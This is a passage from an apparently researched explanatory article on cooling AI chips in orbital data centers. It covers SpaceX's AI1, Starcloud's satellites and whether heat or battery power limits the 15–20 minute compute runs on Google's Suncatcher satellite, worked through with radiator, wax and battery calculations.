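Musk has answered doubts about heat by pointing to SpaceX's experience, telling SpaceNews in March 2026 that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space". The company has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, which is good evidence that it can build reliable cooling hardware in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that SpaceX can cool AI1, because the Starlink satellites are smaller (a V2 Mini spans about 30 metres, by Jin's figures) and none has to cool a full rack of AI chips.

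AI1 has not flown. Notebookcheck reported in July that the first prototypes would launch in early 2027, with mass production later that year. SpaceX says it could begin deploying thousands of AI satellites "as soon as late 2027". On 24 August, Musk said the first launch with Nvidia chips would be in the fourth quarter of 2027 and predicted large-scale operation around 2028, 이 (2026) reported in *머스크의 '우주 AI' 승부수…엔비디아 칩 위성 내년 첫 발사*. The dates are compatible if the early prototypes fly without Nvidia's rack. In November the US communications regulator authorised up to a million of the satellites, with the first to deploy by 2033, Aviation Week reported in *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

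### Starcloud's case for hot radiators

Starcloud once advertised "passive cooling" as a benefit of orbit in *Data Centers in Space*, a launch notice from the startup investor Y Combinator. Johnston now describes heat as one of the company's two hardest problems, along with radiation damage to chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, a 2026 podcast interview, he estimated that his engineers spend 70 percent of their time on heat.

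He agrees with the critics that heat is hard to shed in a vacuum, but he thinks the cold of space is an advantage once engineers have built a radiator that can use it. He wants that radiator to be as hot as possible.

Johnston exaggerated a little when he said that a very small increase in temperature has a huge effect on the heat removed. Warming a radiator from 60 °C to 70 °C raises its output by about 13 percent. Making the radiator much smaller requires a much larger temperature increase, and running the chips hotter shortens their lifespan.

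His alternative is a heat pump, which would take liquid from the chips at 60 °C and deliver the heat to a radiator at 100 °C. After the deductions described earlier for an imperfect view and absorbed heat, each square metre of radiator would then remove about 690 watts instead of 383. In theory, a heat pump needs electricity equal to at least 12 percent of the heat it moves for this temperature rise, and a real machine might need twice that. That electricity also becomes heat, so the radiator would shrink by about 30 percent rather than almost half.

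Powering the pump would require about 24 percent more solar panel area. On a satellite with AI1's proportions, that adds more than 140 square metres of panel to save about 35 square metres of radiator. This could still be worthwhile if the radiator, with its liquid and shielding, weighs more than four times as much per square metre as the panels. But a heat pump is essentially the same machine as a chiller and would use about as much electricity, so a satellite that needed one would lose most of the energy saving that SpaceX claims for orbit.

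### What Starcloud-1 did in orbit

Starcloud-1 launched on 2 November 2025, according to SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in an open satellite database. It weighed about 60 kg and carried five Nvidia chips, including the H100. The flight was meant to test whether a powerful chip could work reliably despite vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Starcloud says that in December the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini and trained NanoGPT, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

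Its cooling system could not support continuous computing. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that his engineers had submerged the whole computer, including the power electronics, in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat as it melts. The temperature stays almost constant until all the material has melted. The chip then has to stop while the material refreezes and its heat escapes through the outside of the satellite.

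Johnston did not name the material, give any temperatures or say how long a run lasted. An estimate using ordinary paraffin wax shows how such a system behaves. A kilogram of wax absorbs about 200,000 joules as it melts, and an H100 can draw up to 700 watts. If the satellite carried 10 kg of wax and could radiate 100 watts, the chip could run at full power for about 55 minutes, then would have to wait about five and a half hours for the wax to refreeze. Doubling the wax would double both times, but the chip would still run only one-seventh of the time, because that share depends on how much heat the satellite can radiate.

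The flight produced encouraging results about the chip itself. Johnston said that, as of the interview, the H100 had not had a fault that required a restart. He added that the power supply and the solid-state drives might need more attention, but did not describe any failures in them. SatNOGS still listed the satellite as operational in May 2026, though the listing does not show how often the H100 was running.

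Starcloud has shown that an H100 can survive launch and do useful work in orbit, but not yet that it can cool one continuously there. It plans to test this on Starcloud-2, a satellite of about 8 kilowatts, where liquid will carry heat from the chips to a large, lightweight radiator that unfolds after launch. Johnston said the system had worked in thermal vacuum chambers and would fly later in 2026. By September, the expected launch had slipped to early 2027, according to TechSpot's *Starcloud wants to mine Bitcoin in space* (2026).

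Starcloud-3 would be far larger, at about 200 kilowatts and three tons, or about 67 kilowatts per ton. That is close to SpaceX's figure of 70 for AI1. The H100 on Starcloud-1 could draw less than 12 kilowatts per ton of satellite, not counting the four other Nvidia chips, and only for limited periods. Johnston called the step from Starcloud-2 to Starcloud-3 "pretty simple", a matter of scaling up. He may be right about the thermal principle, but a radiator 25 times as powerful also has to fold up for launch, open without jamming and hold its coolant for years.

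### The price of free cooling

Cooling in orbit costs little to run, but the radiator has to be built and launched first. Radiating the heat of AI chips takes massive and complex hardware, according to SatNews' *The “Physics Wall”* (2026). In *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (2026), the entrepreneur Tony Pan also argues that cooling in space is far harder than it sounds. SpaceX partly concedes this, since its own page lists mass to orbit among the constraints it must overcome and describes the satellites as large and heavy.

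*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, by the research organisation Forethought, is more favourable. It finds radiative cooling "surprisingly manageable" and says it may even be cheaper than cooling on Earth. It also estimates that an orbital data center may need about 38 percent more supporting hardware, including cooling, over five years, because nobody can replace failed chips and their share of the radiator goes unused.

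A rough calculation shows how much a radiator could weigh before it cost more than cooling on Earth. For a 120-kilowatt computing load, electricity for chillers would cost about $84,000 over five years, assuming the chillers draw 20 percent as much power as the computers and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Water might add $16,000. Building the cooling plant might cost another $240,000, assuming $2 million per megawatt. Orbit would save about $340,000 before the cost of the radiator.

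Forethought puts the present launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. At that price, this money would launch about 230 kg, with nothing left to build the radiator. Spread over AI1's 110 square metres, that is about 2 kg per square metre for the panels, pumps, coolant and shielding together. A bare aluminium sheet 1 mm thick weighs 2.7 kg per square metre. At $250 per kilogram, the same money would launch about 12 kg per square metre, which leaves much more mass for a working radiator.

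## Outside engineers' view: heat is a serious obstacle

Engineers outside Google, SpaceX and Starcloud generally accept that radiators can cool chips in orbit, but they worry about whether the whole cooling system, from the chip to the radiator, will keep working for years on a satellite no technician can visit. A few commentators think even this concern is exaggerated.

### Brandon Lucia on Google's launch

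Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on the Suncatcher launch for NPR. He said the idea sounds "very sci-fi" but that researchers have already proven much of the technology. He also saw heat and upkeep as difficulties.

More computing takes more power, he said, and releases more heat into the "confined environment" of a satellite. The confinement matters because a satellite's volume grows faster than its surface area. If engineers double its length, width and height, it can hold eight times as many chips but has only four times the outer surface, so each square metre must radiate twice as much heat. Powerful satellites therefore need radiators that unfold after launch.

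Lucia pointed out that a technician can walk into a data center on Earth and fix a broken machine. He estimated that such repairs would be 10, maybe 100, times as costly and complex in orbit, so "there has to be a big payoff". This is an informed guess, since nobody has yet maintained a data center in orbit. It also applies less to the present satellite, which Google hopes to run for only a year, than to the large clusters that might follow.

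In its 2025 paper, Google preferred a cooling system without moving parts, but Information Age reported that the satellite moves heat through closed loops of pumped fluid as well as heat pipes. If the report is right, a failed pump could reduce the satellite's cooling for the rest of the mission.

### Other engineers on orbital data centers

Bianca Cefalo, a thermal engineer, argues that spacecraft programs think about heat too late. In her column *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor* (2026) for the satellite trade magazine *Via Satellite*, she writes that often the structure is finished, electronics cover every free surface, and the payload has grown by a few hundred watts before anyone asks where the heat will go. By then, the thermal engineer can no longer move the hottest parts closer to the radiator or enlarge the radiator.

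She writes about small satellites in general and does not discuss Suncatcher. She expects thermal control to become one of the main limits on the growth of orbital data centers. She proposes designing the heat path from the beginning, for example by 3D-printing a panel that carries the structural load, spreads heat and contains its own evaporating fluid.

One of Cefalo's recommendations is that engineers test new materials for the conditions of each mission. She has a commercial interest in this because she co-founded Space DOTS, a British company whose business has included testing materials in orbit. Her technical reason is still sound. A material's performance can change with the powder batch or the direction of printing, so engineers may learn little about the next sample from a successful test of one.

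Her description fits Google's 2025 paper better than it fits Starcloud. Google left cooling for later in that paper, while Starcloud's chief executive estimates that the company's engineers already spend most of their time on heat.

Josep Jornet, a professor at Northeastern University, counts heat, power and radiation among the problems that companies must solve before orbital data centers can operate, according to Contreras in *The Future of Space Computing and the Hurdles for Orbital AI*. In *Building data centers in space is an intriguing idea on paper*, Bilén (2026), a professor of aerospace and electrical engineering at Penn State, also sees major engineering challenges.

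Others are more optimistic. Guillermo Angeris, a researcher in mathematical optimisation, worked through the physics of radiation in *Cooling in space* (2026) to see whether cooling sets a fundamental limit on orbital data centers, and concluded that cooling is "definitely doable". Forethought takes a similarly favourable view, which relies on selective coatings and lightweight carbon-fibre panels.

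Jeremy McCaslin of Synopsys, which sells engineering simulation software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites* that liquid can carry heat away from chips in orbit much as it does on Earth, as long as the loop has a radiator at the end.

These views are compatible with Cefalo's. Angeris's calculation shows that a radiator of the right size can shed heat as fast as the chips produce it, but tests and flight experience are needed to show whether the joints, coatings and pumps will last.

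### Hot spots on the chip

An AI chip produces its heat in a very small area. In an essay on a personal website, Li divides an Nvidia H100's 700 watts by the area of its silicon and gets about 86 watts per square centimetre. A radiator at a temperature the chip could survive sheds about 0.06 watts per square centimetre, so it must have more than a thousand times the area of the silicon. This ratio is higher than the one in Information Age, probably because Li counts only the bare silicon.

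Li adds that the ratio is the same on the ground as in orbit. That is true of cooling by radiation, but a data center on Earth can use moving air or water instead.

Because the heat is so concentrated, small defects can make the chip much hotter. At 86 watts per square centimetre, a layer of contact material 0.1 mm thick with a conductivity of 5 watts per metre per degree adds about 17 °C. If the layer is twice as thick under one corner of the chip, that corner runs roughly another 17 °C hotter, or somewhat less if heat escapes sideways through the silicon.

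Cefalo makes the same point about microscopic gaps. She has worked with one possible remedy, a contact material made of carbon nanotubes, whose upright fibres fill the gaps between the surfaces.

Another remedy is to spread the computing out. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of panels, each with its own share of the chips. The panels would ideally run at only 20 to 30 °C, which allows a larger temperature difference between the chip and the radiating surface. But the chips would be far apart and need long data connections between them.

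### Joints that heat and cool repeatedly

A chip and the board beneath it expand by different amounts as they warm. Silicon grows by about 3 millionths of its length per degree and a typical circuit board by about 15 millionths. Over 20 mm, a 50 °C rise produces a mismatch of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The solder and other layers between them have to absorb that movement every time the chip heats and cools, and eventually the solder can crack.

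*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* uses a standard formula for this kind of fatigue, the Coffin-Manson relation:

Δε/2 = ε′(2N)ᶜ

Δε is the range of permanent strain in each cycle, N is the number of cycles before failure, and ε′ and c are properties of the material. The exponent c is negative, so more strain means fewer cycles before failure. If c is −0.5, a common approximation for metals, doubling the strain cuts the life of the joint to a quarter.

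Engineers then use Miner's rule to add up the damage from temperature cycles of different sizes. They divide the number of cycles of each size by the number that would cause failure, and expect the joint to fail when these fractions add up to about 1. Suppose a joint can survive 10,000 cycles of 60 °C or 40,000 cycles of 30 °C. Running a chip once per orbit at Suncatcher's altitude would put the joint through about 5,200 cycles a year. That would use up 52 percent of the joint's life if each cycle were 60 °C, or 13 percent if each were 30 °C.

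Suncatcher's satellite hardly ever passes through Earth's shadow, which removes one common cause of these temperature cycles. However, its short computing runs add cycles of their own. In this respect, the test could be harder on the joints than continuous computing, which would keep the chips at nearly the same temperature.

Launch adds to the risk by subjecting the TPUs to forces of up to 100 times gravity, according to Information Age. The *Operations, Maintenance* study warns that vibration and shock can cause damage to solder or connectors that appears only when operators switch the hardware on. It also says that radiation and the order of the cycles can make Miner's rule inaccurate. Its figures are design allocations, which it says should be replaced with results from thermal vacuum tests and flight data.

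A phase-change material like the one on Starcloud-1 can reduce the swings. Cefalo recommends using one for short bursts of heat so that engineers don't have to size the whole cooling system for "the worst ten minutes of the mission". University researchers are studying smaller systems. Parks (2025) reported in *Researchers take heat sink experiments to space* that Mickey Clemon of the University of Illinois and colleagues were running heat sink experiments on an orbiting satellite. Their heat sink contains wax, according to Universe Today's *New Heat Sink Tested in Space Uses Melting Wax to Regulate Temperature*.

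### Coatings that darken or wear away

A radiator's coating can become worse at reflecting sunlight while still emitting infrared well, because reflection and emission depend on separate surface properties, according to NASA's guide to spacecraft thermal control.

The Long Duration Exposure Facility, a NASA satellite that carried material samples in orbit from 1984 to 1990, provided direct evidence of how white paints age in space. On its rear side, sunlight darkened a common polyurethane white paint until it absorbed about twice as much solar energy. On the front, single oxygen atoms from the thin upper atmosphere wore away the darkened layer, so the paint stayed white. Z-93, a more durable white paint with a ceramic-like binder, hardly changed.

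The same oxygen atoms also erode plastics. In Turyshev's study, the depth of erosion is the mass lost per atom times the number of atoms that strike each unit of area, divided by the material's density. For bare Kapton, a plastic film common in spacecraft insulation, this comes to several hundredths of a millimetre a year on the front of a satellite at the altitude of the International Space Station. The oxygen is far thinner at 800 km, where Suncatcher flies, so it would erode much less plastic but also do less to clean darkened paint.

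A darker coating matters more when the radiator faces the Sun. If the coated, Sun-facing panel described earlier absorbed 28 percent of the sunlight instead of 14, its capacity for cooling chips at 60 °C would fall from about 436 watts per square metre to about 246. A panel edge-on to the Sun would lose very little. Designers can guard against this loss by keeping radiators edge-on, choosing a stable paint, and sizing the panel for the coating's condition at the end of the mission.

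The laser-treated metal that Fraunhofer described has no coating to peel off, but it can absorb sunlight strongly, so it is better suited to shaded parts.

### Punctures by debris and meteoroids

The more radiator a satellite has, the more likely something is to hit it. Turyshev calculates the chance that a radiator escapes without a puncture as

P₀ = exp(−φAT)

φ is the number of punctures expected per square metre per year, A is the exposed area and T is the time in years. Suppose a radiator of 5 square metres has a 1 percent chance of a puncture during its mission. One of 110 square metres, the size reported for SpaceX's AI1, would have a 20 percent chance under the same conditions, and one of 250 square metres about 40 percent. Actual rates depend on the orbit, the shielding and the size of particle that can break through a tube.

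Small holes have already disabled cooling systems. In December 2022, the Soyuz MS-22 capsule, docked to the International Space Station, lost the coolant from its external radiator loop within hours. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, found a hole less than a millimetre wide and attributed it to a micrometeoroid. It sent up an empty replacement capsule for the crew.

Separate cooling loops limit the damage from a puncture. For a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing, Turyshev's study specifies at least four loops that operators can isolate from one another, and suggests dividing the radiator into about ten panels. A puncture would then remove about 10 percent of the satellite's cooling. The chips could run more slowly, or other satellites could take over some of the work, until a robot replaced the panel.

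More panels reduce the loss from each puncture, but every panel needs its own valves, sensors and pipes. In the study's simplified calculation, the best number of panels grows with the square root of the radiator area, so it doubles if the area quadruples. It also doubles if repairs take four times as long.

The design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* gives each computing unit its own closed water loop, which removes about 2 kilowatts of heat. The loop runs inside an aluminium housing a few centimetres thick around the electronics, where it also protects them from micrometeoroids and radiation. The thin radiator panels outside remain exposed, but a hole in one would stop only the unit it cools.

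### Repair in orbit

In July 2010, a pump failed in one of the International Space Station's two external ammonia cooling loops, and the station lost half of its main cooling capacity. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to install a spare pump that was already on board. An orbital data center would have no crew to make such repairs, so it would have to rely on spare capacity or robots.

The first difficulty is detecting a fault. Turyshev assumes about 100,000 sensor readings every second for each megawatt of computing. To limit false alarms to one every ten days, a simple alarm would have to ignore any reading less than about 6.8 standard deviations from normal, so a slow coolant leak might go unnoticed for a long time. Turyshev therefore recommends combining firm temperature limits with checks on gradual trends and comparisons between similar units.

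If coolant is suddenly lost, a powerful computing module can overheat in about a minute, which leaves no time for a repair. The hardware has to cut its own power within a few seconds. Moving the work to another computer protects the customer's service, but it is too slow to protect the chip.

Spare satellites can cover many of these failures. The study's example has ten active 100-kilowatt satellites and one in reserve. If each of the eleven has a 2 percent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 20 percent, but the chance of losing two or more is only about 2 percent. These figures assume that failures are independent. A faulty software update or a bad batch of pumps could disable several satellites at once, so the study recommends updating the satellites in stages and drawing spare parts from different batches.

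Robots would have to do the maintenance, which the study estimates at about 400 operations a year per megawatt. About 70 of these replace parts that have failed or worn out, and most of the others are planned upgrades. If robots complete 99 percent of the operations without outside help, four a year per megawatt would still need it, or 4,000 a year for a one-gigawatt data center. The study's target for a first system is 99.9 percent.

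Robots controlled from the ground have already replaced batteries and cameras on the space station, and commercial spacecraft have docked with old satellites to extend their lives. No robot has yet performed hundreds of repairs a year or repaired a broken maintenance robot. Making a cooling system repairable also adds weight. The study's allowance for valves, couplings and other parts that let a robot isolate a leak is 1 to 3 kg per kilowatt, or 120 to 360 kg on a satellite with AI1's average computing load.

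Launching replacement parts may cost more than the robots' work. The study's nominal case requires about 6.6 tons of deliveries a year for each megawatt, including upgrades. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching them would cost about $10 million a year. By comparison, electricity for a one-megawatt computing load on Earth costs about $700,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Trucking the same parts to a data center on Earth might cost a few thousand dollars, so Lucia's factor of 100 is too low for transport alone. An operator could save much of the launch cost by skipping upgrades and leaving failed chips in place, but would have older hardware and gradually lose computing capacity.

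## Is the run limit set by heat or by electric power?

The satellite probably runs only one TPU at a time because its electric power is limited, while heat is the likelier reason that the chip must stop after 15 or 20 minutes. However, the evidence published so far does not rule out that the chip stops because a small battery runs down.

### The reports by date

The run limit is the longest time a TPU on the satellite can compute before it must stop. Six days before launch, Haslam (2026) reported a limit of 15 minutes in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, for Tom's Hardware, and attributed it to overheating. On 30 October, after the satellite had answered its first prompt, TechCrunch reported a limit of about 20 minutes in an article that Stanciuc summarised for The Next Web two days later. On 31 October, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *太空里也能跑AI？*, also gave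 about 20 minutes but named both heat and energy as causes.

| Date in 2026 | Report | Run limit | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Haslam | 15 minutes | Overheating |
| 1 October | NPR | 15 minutes | Heat management |
| 29 October | Rojas | 15 minutes | Heat management |
| 30 October | TechCrunch, as summarised by Stanciuc | About 20 minutes, one TPU at a time | 1-kilowatt power limit |
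| 31 October | IT之家 | About 20 minutes | Heat and energy load |
| 5 November | Information Age | 15 minutes | Heat |

The 15-minute figure was a plan, since both early reports appeared before any TPU had worked in orbit. NPR named no source for the figure, but it probably came from Google, because Beals had published Google's post about the satellite's hardware and cooling the day before Haslam's article. Google could have given the figure in that post or in a briefing to reporters.

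The two later reports of the 15-minute figure are not evidence that anyone timed a run in orbit. Rojas repeated NPR's explanation almost word for word. Information Age wrote in the present tense that the satellite has to pause every 15 minutes, but its source was a website called Global Data Center Hub.

The 20 minutes could be a newer figure from Google, but its origin is also unclear. According to Stanciuc's summary, a Google spokesperson told TechCrunch only that the satellite was working normally. The haiku was too light a task to test either limit. IT之家 reports that the team had already switched on the host computer and the tray that holds the TPUs and completed some early machine learning tests. It does not say how long those tests lasted or name a source for the two causes it gives. It published about seven hours after Google announced the haiku and may have combined what others had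 reported.

### Why only one chip runs at a time

A shortage of power can easily explain the limit of one chip. The solar panels produce up to 1 kilowatt, which everything switched on has to share. Google measured a maximum of 192 watts for the TPU v4, an older chip. If the chips in orbit draw twice as much, four would need about 1.5 kilowatts. Two would need about 770 watts, which might not leave enough for the host computer, the radio and the satellite's other systems.

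The same shortage does not explain why one chip has to stop. The panels are in sunlight almost all the time, so a chip that needs less power than they can spare could run all day. If a run has to end after 20 minutes, either heat builds up in the satellite until the chip is too hot, or a battery empties.

Stanciuc's sentence on the power limit covers both the single chip and the 20 minutes. TechCrunch may have meant that power limits only the number of chips, and given the run length as a separate fact. In that case, its report would not conflict with NPR's explanation.

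The difference between 15 and 20 minutes is also too small to show that the causes differ. Run length depends on how hard the chip is working and how warm the satellite is at the start, so one satellite with one heat limit could easily produce both figures.

### How heat ends a run

The temperature of the hardware follows from a balance between the heat that arrives and the heat that leaves:

C·dT/dt = P + Q − εσAT⁴

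C is the heat capacity of the parts that warm up together, in joules per kelvin. T is their temperature in kelvins, t is time in seconds, and dT/dt is their rate of warming. P is the electric power that the electronics turn into heat, and Q is the heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth, both in watts. The last term is the heat that the radiator emits under the radiation law, where ε is the radiator's emissivity, A is its area and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant.

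When a chip starts work, its power P jumps and its temperature rises toward a steady value. If that value is above the chip's maximum allowed temperature, the run limit is the time the chip takes to reach that maximum.

For example, this can limit a run to 15 minutes on an invented satellite whose computer has a heat load of 600 watts. For simplicity, the example assumes that the radiator removes a constant 200 watts, after subtracting the heat it absorbs. The other 400 watts warm 10 kg of aluminium, which can rise by 40 kelvins before the chip is too hot.

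Warming one kilogram of aluminium by one kelvin takes about 900 joules, so the metal can absorb 10 × 900 × 40 = 360,000 joules. At 400 joules per second, that takes 900 seconds, or 15 minutes. The chip then stops and the radiator keeps removing 200 watts, so the metal takes 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes, to cool to its starting temperature.

The computer runs for 15 minutes out of every 45, so its duty cycle, the share of time it runs, is one third.

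| Change to the invented satellite | Run | Pause | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 min | 30 min | 33% |
| Heat load of 500 W instead of 600 W | 20 min | 30 min | 40% |
| 20 kg of aluminium instead of 10 kg | 30 min | 60 min | 33% |
| Radiator removes 300 W instead of 200 W | 20 min | 20 min | 50% |
| Radiator removes 600 W | No limit | None | 100% |

In this simplified case, the duty cycle equals the heat the radiator removes divided by the heat load, because all the heat from one run has to leave before the next can start. Adding metal lengthens both the runs and the pauses, as with the wax on Starcloud-1. Cutting the heat load from 600 watts to 500 raises the run limit from 15 minutes to 20.

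A real radiator removes more heat as it warms. Suppose the invented satellite has 0.7 square metres of radiator, which warms from 20 °C to 60 °C during a run. After the deductions for view and absorbed heat described earlier, it removes about 119 watts at the start and 268 watts at the end. The run still lasts about 15 minutes, but the pause grows to about 34 minutes because cooling slows as the radiator gets colder. An operator could run the chip for a slightly larger share of the time by restarting it before the metal had cooled completely, which would make both the runs and the pauses shorter.

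The accounts published after the launch that give Suncatcher's run limit don't give the length of the pauses, so its duty cycle is unknown. If it rested for 5 minutes after every 15-minute run, it would compute for 75 percent of the time. If it ran for 15 minutes once per orbit, which takes about 101 minutes at its altitude, it would compute for only 15 percent. The same run limit would therefore allow five times as much work in the first case as in the second.

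### How a battery ends a run

A battery stores electrical energy much as the aluminium stores heat, and a similar balance describes it:

dE/dt = S − L

E is the energy in the battery, S is the power the solar panels supply, and L is the power the satellite uses. When L is larger than S, the battery supplies the difference until E falls to the lowest level the operators allow.

Suppose the computer on the invented satellite needs 600 watts, but the panels can supply it with only 300 after powering the other systems. A battery with 100 watt-hours of usable energy can supply the missing 300 watts for 20 minutes. When the computer stops, the panels can use the 300 watts to recharge the battery in another 20 minutes, if charging losses are small. The duty cycle is then one half.

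A battery could therefore set the 20-minute limit, if the satellite needs more power during a run than its panels supply. This could happen even with only one TPU running. The panels produce at most 1 kilowatt, and less whenever the satellite turns them partly away from the Sun, for example to point an antenna or a laser. The host computer also uses power, and the three idle TPUs may too if they share a tray with the active one. Google measured about 90 watts for an idle TPU v4.

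### Batteries on the satellite

According to Stanciuc, Omar Sanseviero, who works on the Gemma models at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the model had run on stored solar energy. This implies a battery, so the battery explanation remains possible even though NPR reported that the orbit "eliminates the need for carrying heavy batteries or backup power".

The two statements are compatible if the battery is small. An ordinary satellite that uses 1 kilowatt in low Earth orbit needs about 580 watt-hours to get through about 35 minutes of darkness on each orbit. Draining a battery deeply thousands of times wears it out faster, so designers might use only 30 percent of the charge each time. The satellite would then need nearly 2,000 watt-hours of battery, weighing about 13 kg. The battery in the example above stores 100 usable watt-hours. Even with three times that capacity to reduce wear, it would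 weigh only about 2 kg.

Google's earlier wording was also more cautious than NPR's. In its November 2025 project description, reproduced in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Project Suncatcher*, Google wrote that the orbit "reduces the need for heavy onboard batteries". NPR may have changed "reduces" to "eliminates" when it paraphrased.

Suncatcher almost certainly has a battery. A satellite needs power between leaving the rocket and pointing its panels at the Sun. Its radio and control systems also have to survive eclipses. In a dawn-dusk orbit at 800 km, these occur for about ten weeks around one of the solstices and last up to about 17 minutes per orbit.

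Sanseviero's remark is still weak evidence that the battery sets the run limit. Sanseviero works on the language model, not the satellite's power system, and may have meant only that the satellite is solar-powered. Even if the battery did power the computing that produced the haiku, those few seconds would hardly have drained it.

### When both limits apply

Heat and electric power can both limit the invented satellite's run at the same time. With the 200-watt radiator, heat sets the limit because the chip overheats after 15 minutes, when the battery still has 25 of its 100 watt-hours left. Solving the heat problem would add only five minutes before the battery ran out. With a 300-watt radiator, the chip reaches its maximum temperature after 20 minutes, exactly when the battery runs out.

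Nearly all the electricity the computer uses becomes heat, so if the panels can supply it with only 300 watts on average, the radiator has to remove only 300 watts on average. A larger radiator would add weight without allowing any more computing. Engineers who size the panels and radiator for the same duty cycle would end up with similar heat and power limits, so such a match need not be a coincidence. Both causes that IT之家 names could be correct.

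Google's engineers can tell whether heat or electric power limits a run by using measurements that satellites routinely send to the ground. The most useful are the chip's temperature and the battery's charge when a run ends. The next most useful is the time until another run can start.

| Measurement | If heat sets the limit | If the battery sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature at shutdown | At its allowed maximum | Below the maximum |
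| Battery charge at shutdown | Above its allowed minimum | At the minimum |
| Time before the next full run | Depends on how fast the hardware cools | Depends on how fast the battery recharges |
| Run that starts with warm hardware | Shorter | About the same |
| Run in Earth's shadow | Slightly longer | Much shorter |

Earth's shadow is a particularly good test because it affects the two limits in opposite directions. Without sunlight, the satellite absorbs less heat, so a chip limited by heat could run a little longer. But the panels produce no power, so the battery in the example would have to supply all 600 watts and would last only 10 minutes. If Google operates the satellite for a full year as planned, the mission will include the eclipse season.

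Running the chip more slowly would also separate the effects of heat and power. At 300 watts, the invented computer would need no energy from the battery, so power would not limit its run. It would still overheat after an hour, because the radiator removes only 200 watts.

The measurements might also show that neither limit had been reached, with the chip well below its maximum temperature and the battery well above its minimum when the run ended. Operators of a new satellite often stop a test early to be safe, and 15 and 20 minutes are round numbers that people tend to choose for a timer. If the runs were stopped early, the engineers could extend them step by step without changing any hardware.

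### Melting materials

If heat sets the run limit, designers can lengthen runs by adding a material that absorbs heat as it melts, like the one that cooled the H100 on Starcloud's first satellite.

Melting a kilogram of paraffin wax takes about 200,000 joules, while warming a kilogram of aluminium by 40 kelvins takes only 36,000. Adding 2 kg of wax to the invented satellite, with its constant 200-watt radiator, would lengthen its runs from about 15 minutes to 32, and the pause between runs from 30 minutes to about 63. Getting the same effect from aluminium would take about 11 kg extra.

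The wax's melting point has to be far enough below the temperature at which the chip must stop for heat to flow from the chip into the wax. It also has to be well above the temperature the radiator would cool to on its own, or the wax would freeze very slowly between runs.

Melting wax can raise the duty cycle slightly when the radiator's output depends on its temperature. The 0.7-square-metre radiator described above removes less heat as it cools toward 20 °C. If wax that melts at 50 °C keeps the radiator near that temperature during both the run and the pause, the radiator removes about 225 watts throughout, and the duty cycle rises from about 31 percent to 38 percent. Adding more wax would not raise it further, because the gain comes from keeping the radiator hot.

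Getting heat into the wax quickly is difficult because wax conducts heat only about a thousandth as well as aluminium. Suppose 400 watts enter the wax through a flat plate with an area of 0.1 square metres. Once the first 5 mm of wax has melted, the plate has to be about 100 °C hotter than the solid wax beyond that layer to keep 400 watts flowing through it. On Earth, warm melted wax would rise and carry some of the heat with it, but this does not happen in orbit, so a ground test can make the design look better than it is.

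Metal fins solve much of this problem. If fins spread the same 2 kg of wax over a square metre of metal, the layer is only about 2.5 mm thick, and the temperature difference falls to about 5 °C. But the fins take up space and weight that could have been used for more wax. Wax also expands by roughly a tenth when it melts, so the container needs room for the expansion.

The research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2026) is developing a 3D-printed heatsink that uses melting materials, for systems where space and weight are limited. A 3D printer can make thin, branching fins that would be hard to cut from a block of metal.

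A melting material would not help Suncatcher much if the battery sets the run limit. In the combined example with the 200-watt radiator, the wax would let the chip run past 15 minutes, but the battery would still run out after 20.

### A limit of this satellite

Google could have built a satellite that ran its TPU continuously, but it would have needed a larger radiator, more solar panels or both. Short runs are enough for a first test, because engineers can learn in 15 minutes whether a chip computes correctly in orbit. They can also repeat the run hundreds of times during the year to see whether radiation and temperature changes damage the chip.

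Large communications satellites have removed several kilowatts of heat continuously for years, and the International Space Station removes far more, so no physical law requires a computer in orbit to stop after 15 minutes. As far as heat is concerned, the run limit depends on the satellite's heat load, heat capacity, radiator and maximum temperature, all of which its designers choose within limits.

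A chip with a large enough radiator would never have to pause. Information Age attributes the pauses to the difference between the heat a square metre of TPU produces and the heat a square metre of radiator can remove, but that difference only determines how large the radiator has to be.

For the same reason, a longer run alone would not show that Google had solved the cooling problem. Its engineers could double the run time by adding metal or wax without increasing the computing the satellite does per day. To show that a design can support continuous work, they would have to run the chip until its temperature stopped rising and the battery was no longer losing charge.

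The extra power planned for the two 2027 satellites could let more TPUs run at once, but not necessarily for longer. If the invented satellite's panels could spare 600 watts instead of 300, its computer would no longer need the battery. But the radiator would still shed only 200 watts, so the computer would still have to stop after 15 minutes. If the satellite used the extra power to run a second computer alongside the first, the heat load would double to 1,200 watts and the run limit would fall to 6 minutes.

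## How much radiator would continuous computing need, and what would it cost to launch?

A satellite with 120 kilowatts of chips, the average load in SpaceX's first Starmind design, needs roughly 100 to 160 square metres of radiator panel to compute without pausing. This assumes the panels run at 60 °C and radiate from both faces. If the panels weigh 5 kg per square metre, launching them would cost about $800 to $1,300 per kilowatt of computing at the launch price Google thinks possible by about 2035. At the price Google uses for today, it would cost 18 times as much.

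### Area in steady state

At 60 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of radiator surface emits 627 watts, so one kilowatt needs about 1.6 square metres, ignoring absorbed heat. A load of 120 kilowatts needs 191 square metres of surface. If both faces of each panel have a clear view of space, that is 96 square metres of panel, about half a singles tennis court. One gigawatt, the size of a very large data center on Earth, needs 0.8 square kilometres of panel at 60 °C, or 1.3 square kilometres at 20 °C.

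Absorbed heat increases these areas. Turyshev calculates the radiating surface as

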